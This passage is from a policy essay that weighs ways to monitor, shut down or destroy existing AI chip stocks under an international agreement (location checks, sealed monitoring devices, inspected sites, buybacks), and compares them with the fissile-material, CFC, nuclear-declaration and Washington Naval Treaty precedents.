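Nvidia has campaigned against the idea under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, replies that the text rules out any requirement for a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The owner would control the location software, which could not read the models or data on the chip. Companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Sites with no outside network connection could use audits instead.

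The reply is convincing about kill switches but less so about security in general. A timing check adds no new circuits, and supporters argue that it would use channels that data centers already trust. Still, any program that runs on a server and communicates with outsiders gives attackers another way to try to get in. CSIS warns that foreign customers may trust American technology less. Supporters expect the checks to help trade, because a government that can check where chips are can approve more exports at acceptable risk.

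Critics have also doubted that the technology would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia now requires some customers to install location software, which is strong evidence that tracking is feasible for its recent chips.

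A better objection to location tracking is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Inspectors would need customer records to distinguish between these uses.

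The privacy concessions also limit what the software can enforce. If the owner controls the software and it cannot slow or stop the chip, it can report a violation but not prevent one. If a registered chip stops responding, inspectors at least have a reason to visit.

### Retrofitted monitoring devices

An owner can remove a program in minutes, but hardware that inspectors install and seal is harder to remove without leaving traces. Nobody can practically add circuits to a finished chip, so the tamper-resistant devices that Aarne and Petrie proposed for new accelerators are not an option for existing ones. But two of the technologies that Baker and colleagues describe can sit outside the chip: sensors that measure power use and devices that intercept data traveling between chips.

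To fit a monitoring device, technicians would shut down the server, attach the device to its network cables or power supply, seal the cabinet and test that the server still works. Inspectors could then look for signs of training, since chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate users' requests.

MIRI estimates that retrofitting could take one to two years if authorities are already tracking the chips. Installation alone should not take that long. If the 19.3 million accelerators sold by September 2025 sat in servers of eight, there would be about 2.4 million servers. At one hour per server and 2,000 working hours a year, 1,200 teams could finish in a year. The hour is a guess, but even at five hours the work would need only 6,000 teams. Designing a device that rival governments both trust, and making millions of them, would probably take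 longer than installation. Each government would want to make sure the other had not built a spying tool into the device.

Production would also have to stop, or new chips would have to come with their own devices. Otherwise, if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, retrofitting every existing chip would cover only about 16 percent of capacity after two years.

Much of the publicly announced work in 2025 and 2026 was on software such as Fleet Intelligence, which is useful to cloud companies even without an agreement. A sealed device on a network cable has less commercial appeal, so governments would probably have to pay for its development. The owner can bypass even a good device by running an extra cable around it, and a broken seal reveals tampering only if someone checks it.

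### Monitored sites

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore starts with human inspectors. They would have ongoing physical access to the chips, which robust checks on chip use will probably require at first. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. These would allow finer control, so owners could use more of their chips for safe purposes with fewer inspections.

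Moving existing chips into fewer places makes controlling them practical. Large data centers could admit inspectors and keep running, but smaller owners would need somewhere to send their chips, and power is scarce. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, sites receiving a million H100-equivalents would need about a gigawatt. Chips could be kept in sealed storage until enough power is available.

Inspectors would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. At the speed assumed in the draft, the 16 H100s that an owner may keep outside monitored sites would complete 10^22 operations in about a week. An owner could therefore use these chips for training that required approval, and inspectors would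 need other evidence to detect it.

A chip that an owner reports as broken may still work, or may supply parts for repairing another. That is the reason for keeping broken chips on the register until the Coalition Technical Body certifies their destruction, though it is a nuisance for honest owners, who have to store hardware that no longer works.

A chip can move to a monitored site without changing owners, but its owner may lose income while it is offline or if the agreement forbids its most profitable use. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. Companies would probably go to court over whether relocation or a limit on use counts as taking, and other countries have different rules. If Amazon sells $8 billion worth of chips and leases them back, as it reportedly plans to, the buyer would own the chips but Amazon would lose the use of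 them if they were moved or restricted, so both might ask for compensation.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that verification might leak sensitive information. Companies could find the risk of leaks hard to accept, because an inspector who can tell training from ordinary use may also learn which customers a company serves and how its models work.

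### Verified shutdown

Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it computes. At a large site, a power meter would show at once if someone restarted most of the chips. Inspectors could disconnect the power supplies, seal the racks and install cameras. They would not need to see any models, customer data or software.

A verified shutdown could start within hours at sites where inspectors were already present, and it would suit a crisis in which governments wanted to stop first and negotiate details later. It would also end every lawful use of the chips, so compensation claims and pressure to switch the chips back on would grow each month.

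A country that expelled the inspectors could restart in a few hours or days. Storing the power supplies or network equipment in another country would lengthen the delay, but a government that expected to leave could stockpile replacements, since these are ordinary goods.

### Purchase and destruction

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the United States and China agree to destroy part of their chip stocks. Destroyed chips need no monitoring, and inspectors from each country could watch the other's chips being shredded. They would first have to test that each chip works, because an owner required to give up 90 percent of its chips would start with the broken ones.

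Destroying most of a country's chips can still leave enough for very large computations. Suppose China has about 2 million H100-equivalents and destroys 90 percent. The remaining 200,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about six days, compared with 14 hours for the full stock. The cut matters more for larger projects, since a run of 10^28 operations would take 1.6 years instead of 58 days. The remaining chips would still need monitoring unless almost the entire stock were destroyed.

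How many chips each country destroys would also be contentious. The United States has at least seven times as many chips as China. If both destroyed 90 percent of their chips, that ratio would stay the same. If both destroyed a million H100-equivalents, China would lose half its stock and the United States about 7 percent.

Destroying 90 percent of the September 2026 stock of about 42 million H100-equivalents would remove roughly 38 million, but unless production also stopped, factories working at that quarter's estimated pace would replace them in about 13 months. Dismantling the supply chain as well would give the longest warning of a violation, but Scher and colleagues accept a shorter warning to preserve access to current AI applications that they consider safe. Their draft gives up some security to reduce the economic loss, which might also make more countries willing to join.

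Chip prices give a rough idea of that loss. The 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give works out to $31,250 per H100. A GB300 costs about $40,000 and does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s, so each H100-equivalent costs only about $16,000.

| Chips bought | At $16,000 per H100e | At $31,250 per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the end-2025 stock (200,000 H100e) | $3.2 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Holdings of specialized clouds and small buyers (about 4 million H100e) | $64 billion | $125 billion |
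| Entire end-2025 stock (20 million H100e) | $320 billion | $625 billion |
| Entire September 2026 stock (42 million H100e) | $670 billion | $1.3 trillion |

These figures leave out buildings and power equipment, which would also lose much of their value. But many chips are several years old, and Google and Amazon get their own designs for less than Nvidia charges. If an agreement stopped production before the purchase, scarcity would raise the price.

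A government could instead buy only the chips that are hardest to monitor. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners to hand over chips from the smallest clusters. This is cheap compared with searching thousands of buildings, and if the offer includes an amnesty, it gives holders of smuggled chips a reason to come forward. But if factories are still selling chips, owners can use the money to buy newer ones.

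### Parts, support and electricity

A government may also try to control old chips by restricting the support they need. The United States, for example, could forbid Nvidia to supply spare parts, repairs or software updates to owners who refuse monitoring. If chip production were halted, this would partly replace the leverage the government now gets from controlling the supply of new chips.

Withholding spare parts and repairs would work slowly, because most chips run for years without either. If chips needed replacing as often as the H100s on the Delta cluster, owners denied spares would lose less than 1 percent of their fleet in the first year. American pressure would hardly affect buyers of smuggled chips, who already manage without official support, or Huawei, which maintains its own accelerators.

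Withholding support would work better as part of a bargain. An owner who expects to get no new chips for years might accept a monitoring device in exchange for guaranteed repairs, because each working chip would be worth more.

Cutting off electricity works much faster. A utility can disconnect a data center in minutes, and the machines stop once batteries and backup generators run out. But some data centers generate their own power with gas turbines, so a government would have to cut off their fuel. A site with 100 H100-equivalents can run on a small generator.

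Normally, only the government on whose territory a data center stands can order its power cut off. Cutting power is therefore a strong tool against a company that disobeys the government, but it is almost useless against a government's own secret project.

### Speed, cooperation and reversibility

The fastest options need inspectors or officials who already know where the chips are.

| Option | Time to take effect | Cooperation required | How easily someone could reverse it |
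|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | About a year to set up, by Avellar's definition of near-term methods | Chip designers supply the software and owners keep it running | An owner can remove the software in minutes |
| Retrofitted devices | One to two years if authorities already track the chips | Owners give physical access and rival governments trust the device | Removal is quick but leaves traces |
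| Monitored sites | From the first day for the largest clusters to two years for the smallest | Governments admit foreign inspectors | A government can expel inspectors and keep the chips |
| Verified shutdown | Hours at sites with inspectors | Governments admit inspectors and owners give up all use | Hours or days |
| Purchase and destruction | Probably months for known chips | Owners sell, or their government compels them | Only new production can replace the chips |
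| Withholding parts and support | Years | Chip designers and their governments; owners need not agree | Quickly, by resuming supplies |
| Cutting electricity | Minutes to days at known sites | The local government or utility | Minutes, once power returns |

Reversible measures are easier to accept, because a country that finds its rival cheating can restart its own chips, but they are also easier to abandon. Two governments that did not trust each other could start with a verified shutdown, then destroy sealed chips in matching batches while inspectors from both sides watched. If one government stopped, the other would have lost only one more batch than its rival and could restart its remaining chips.

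## How earlier agreements handled existing stocks

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the clearest precedent for limiting what countries already own. Five naval powers agreed to scrap battleships and to build new ones only as replacements. Diplomats have tried for three decades to start talks on ending the production of nuclear explosives, but still disagree about whether to include existing stocks. The Montreal Protocol ended most production of ozone-destroying chemicals but allowed those already in buildings and refrigerators to leak out. In South Africa and North Korea, inspectors used physical evidence and production records to test whether governments had declared everything they had made, with very different results.

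### Fissile material made before a ban

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), known as fissile materials. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty, the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, to ban producing these materials for weapons. The job of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 countries in Geneva that decides by consensus.

The Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon worked out a mandate for the talks that mentioned only a ban on production. Shannon (1995) recorded in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* that some delegations read this as future production only, some thought it included past production, and others also wanted to discuss how countries manage the material. The mandate won consensus by leaving them all free to raise these issues once talks began. In 2018 delegates were still divided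 over whether it left enough "constructive ambiguity" to include stocks, according to UN Geneva (2019).

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. Russia and the United States have more than 90 percent of each, based on figures in Podvig's *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* (2024). Only the American and British figures for weapon material rest on official data, according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*.

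Russia and the United States stopped producing fissile material for weapons decades ago, so a ban on new production would require little of them. Podvig estimates that Pakistan, by contrast, can add up to 40 kilograms of plutonium a year to its stock of about 500 kilograms, which equals at least 12 years of production.

Pakistan has refused to let talks on a production cutoff start unless they explicitly cover stocks. It argues that a cutoff would require no sacrifice from the countries with the most material, while leaving Pakistan permanently behind India. Pakistan's *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015) would exempt material in deployed warheads and stored warhead components. Countries would shrink their other weapons reserves through balanced reductions and put material from retired warheads, naval fuel and civilian stocks under inspection. IPFM (2014) pointed out that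 India and Pakistan had similar numbers of warheads, so an earlier version of the proposal would in effect have given Pakistan parity with India.

The United States replies that new production is the more urgent and practical problem. McKernan (2023), speaking as its deputy representative in Geneva, said that existing stocks are technically hard to account for and verify, and that linking them to new production had blocked progress on both. The *U.S. Statement at the 2018 NPT PrepCom* (2018) said more bluntly that talks had stalled because a few countries wanted to keep producing.

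Estimates of the stocks give each side some support. In 2014 IPFM estimated that India had 0.57 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and Pakistan had 0.17. Podvig's figures for 2023 are 0.7 and 0.5 tonnes. Pakistan nearly tripled its stock while it blocked the talks, which fits the American suspicion. But India's stock of plutonium from power reactors, which worries Pakistan most, grew from about 5 tonnes to about 10. Podvig thinks India is unlikely to use that material directly in weapons, though it could in theory.

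Like Pakistan, Cuba and Egypt want a treaty that covers stocks, and both asked for one in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Pakistan now says that the Shannon mandate "has outlived its utility".

McKernan also argued that countries had reduced their excess stocks further than they would have by waiting for a treaty. Russia did convert about 500 tonnes of HEU from weapons into reactor fuel, and the United States eliminated or converted about 163 tonnes of its own. Material that the two countries only promised to dispose of is less certain to stay out of weapons. In 2010 each committed to eliminate 34 tonnes of plutonium, but Russia suspended the program in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025. The United States had ended its own disposal program that May and offered the plutonium to industry. France says it will use material from weapons it retired in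 the 1990s to make new ones as necessary. Keeping chips in sealed storage would carry the same risk of reuse, which shredding them would eliminate.

Podvig suggests a middle course in which countries declare their stocks but don't have to eliminate them. They could declare material inside weapons separately and defer verifying it, so that inspectors would not need access to the weapons. Militaries might accept a similar arrangement for their data centers. But a declaration loses value if nobody updates it. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium in 2017. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, notes that the last treaty-based declarations of US and Russian strategic deployments ended when New START expired in February 2026.

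### CFCs in foams and refrigerators

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It does not limit releases from existing equipment (Walter-Terrinoni, 2026), so a country can comply while its old refrigerators and insulating foams keep leaking. Scientists call the CFCs still inside them "banks".

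Developed countries phased out CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Emissions fell more slowly, because most of the chemicals escape years or decades after manufacture. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, combined industry data with atmospheric measurements to estimate the size of the remaining stocks, known as banks. They found that the banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 were larger than recent international assessments had suggested, and could account for much of current emissions.

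Between 2000 and 2020, leaks from the banks had the same warming effect as 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Inside Climate News' *Long Phased-Out Refrigeration and Insulation Chemicals Still Widely in Use* compares this to the emissions of 270 million cars over the same 20 years. Destroying everything that remained in 2020 would have prevented another 9 billion tonnes and made the ozone layer recover six years sooner. These figures are model estimates, because nobody can measure the leaks from every building.

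Policymakers left the banks alone partly because they looked small. The simplest estimate is a subtraction:

CFCs in banks = CFCs ever produced − CFCs ever emitted

Scientists infer past emissions from the amount of a gas in the air and the rate at which the atmosphere destroys it. This method implied that no banks should remain, according to Technology Networks, but small errors in the figures for production or atmospheric lifetime change the result greatly. A chip inventory based only on totals is similarly sensitive to small errors.

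The banks were also harder to regulate in practice than production, because there were a limited number of chemical producers, while the banks were scattered through millions of buildings and appliances. Removing old foam from walls also costs money, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Evaluating Options for Sustainably Financed Action on ODS and HFC Banks* (2026) was still comparing ways to finance the work. The Protocol does not count recycled CFCs as production, so owners could keep using them to service equipment they already had.

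The poorly measured banks later made cheating harder to assess. When CFC-11 emissions rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists had to work out whether old foam or new production was responsible, and eventually traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2021), a campaign group, cites an estimate that 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 had gone into foam banks. It says such estimates are wide partly because of the lack of data about the banks. An uncounted stock of chips could similarly hide an undeclared factory, because inspectors who detected unexplained computing would not know whether old or new chips were responsible.

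### Testing a declaration against the evidence

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors could weigh the highly enriched uranium it declared, but to check whether there was more, they had to reconstruct what its pilot enrichment plant had produced since the late 1970s.

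Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and leaves a much larger amount of waste uranium with less of it. The plant's records therefore had to balance:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in waste − losses

The waste makes this difficult. If a hypothetical plant has left 500 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured uranium-235 content amounts to 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Each South African bomb used about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

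The first balance contained an apparent discrepancy. South Africa opened its operating records and let inspectors visit sites beyond those it had declared, and further work on the plant's history reduced the gap. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared HEU was consistent with what the plant could have produced. A year earlier, it had warned that proving a declaration complete is inherently difficult in a country with a long-running nuclear program. A quantity too small to distinguish from measurement error could still have been missing.

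President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear bombs only in March 1993. By then, inspectors had been checking the highly enriched uranium recovered from them for more than a year without official confirmation of its source.

North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear site and analyzed the traces. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then dates the operation:

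americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = e^(0.0484 t) − 1

Here t is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The Yongbyon samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same separation.

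The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The missing plutonium could have been grams or kilograms, and US intelligence agencies thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. Inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, which might have narrowed the range. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve a record of where each had been, which destroyed much of the evidence about the reactor's past operation. A deal with the United States that October froze plutonium production but postponed the question of past production for years. According to Baker, later inspection agreements known as Additional Protocols made it much easier politically to investigate suspect sites.

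Inspectors could use records of wafers, memory stacks and packaging to check chip stocks, as they used the enrichment plant's records in South Africa. The chip records would probably be easier to reconcile, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers. But an empty server hall has no equivalent of americium to show how many chips ran there or when. If a government falsified its records and removed the hardware, inspectors would have little physical evidence to check the records against.

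### Scrapping and replacing battleships

When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, American shipyards were building 15 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) that would have displaced a combined 618,000 tons. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships, finished and unfinished, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The treaty adopted most of his plan and added France and Italy.

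It listed by name every capital ship that each country could keep. Most of the others had to be unfit for combat within six months of the treaty's entry into force and scrapped within 18 months. The treaty also set the total that each fleet would eventually reach through replacement:

| Country | Initially retained (tons) | Limit after replacement (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 |
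| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 barred its signatories, with a few exceptions, from starting new capital ships for ten years. After that, a country could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, following a schedule that listed which old ships each new one would replace. The country had to begin scrapping the old ship by the time the new one was finished. A similar rule for chips would prevent the temporary growth that a fixed annual quota would allow while few existing chips were old enough to retire.

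The negotiators also needed a common unit, and they chose "standard displacement," the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. They limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches, so a country could not use its tonnage for a few enormous ships. For existing ships, they restricted most rebuilding to protection against aircraft and submarines, and allowed at most 3,000 extra tons per ship. Upgrades would be harder to limit in an AI agreement, because better algorithms can improve the performance of old chips without any physical change that an inspector could measure.

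The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Each government notified the others when it began, finished or replaced a capital ship, and a battleship was too large to build or keep in secret for long. Lighter ships caused more trouble. The treaty limited the size of cruisers to 10,000 tons each but not their number, so the navies competed in building them until a further treaty in 1930 restricted the three largest fleets. Japan and Italy also built cruisers well over the weight limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

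### How AI chips differ

| Stock | Durability | Visibility | Owners | Stock compared with yearly production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and HEU | Half-lives of 24,000 years for plutonium-239 and 700 million for uranium-235 | Small amounts are easy to hide | Mostly governments | At least 12 years for Pakistan's plutonium; no current weapons production in Russia or the United States |
| CFC banks | Often decades | Scattered, but leaks show up in the atmosphere | Millions of households and businesses | Almost no production remains for these uses |
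| Capital ships in 1922 | About 20 years before replacement | Very hard to hide | Five governments | Nearly five years for the United States in 1921, if the ships under construction took four years to build |
| AI chips | Probably seven to twelve years under a strict cap | Large sites are visible, but small ones are easy to hide | Five companies own 71 percent, and many others own the rest | About a year and a half by capacity |

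The fissile material debate most resembles the bargaining problem for AI. A halt to chip production would leave China with perhaps a seventh of the American stock, much as a ban on producing fissile material would leave Pakistan behind India. Plutonium lasts so long that a production ban alone would preserve that imbalance indefinitely. But chips wear out, so negotiators could change each country's share by setting replacement quotas, without destroying working chips. The Washington Naval Treaty took this approach with France, setting its limit after replacement about a fifth below the tonnage it initially kept.

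Delaying an agreement does much more harm with chips than with fissile material. The world's stock of highly enriched uranium has barely changed in recent years, so the United States and Russia would hold roughly the same stocks if they signed a fissile material treaty next year instead of today. The stock of AI chips probably more than doubled in the year to September 2026.

The CFCs left in existing equipment are a poor guide to how missed chips would do harm. CFCs can leak from a refrigerator without anyone intending it, while an unused chip does nothing until someone connects and powers it. The harm from CFCs also rises roughly in proportion to the amount released, so missing 1 percent of them leaves about 1 percent of the damage, but a small number of missed chips can be enough for a prohibited training run. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the atmosphere, and they have no comparable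 way to measure the world's total computing power.

Chips resemble plutonium more closely on this point. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, which is 0.006 percent of the material available for weapons. The share of the chip stock needed to perform 10^26 operations in a year was similarly small at the end of 2025, at 0.016 percent. However, the inspectors in South Africa had to reconstruct the history of one pilot plant, whereas a chip may have passed through a distributor, a server builder and several owners.

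The comparison with battleships is weakest on ownership. Warships earned no income and were expensive to run, so scrapping them saved governments money. AI chips are mostly private property, and their owners earn money from them. Hughes could offer to sink American battleships because his government owned them. A US president who wanted to offer Google's chips would have to buy them or find a legal way to make Google give them up.
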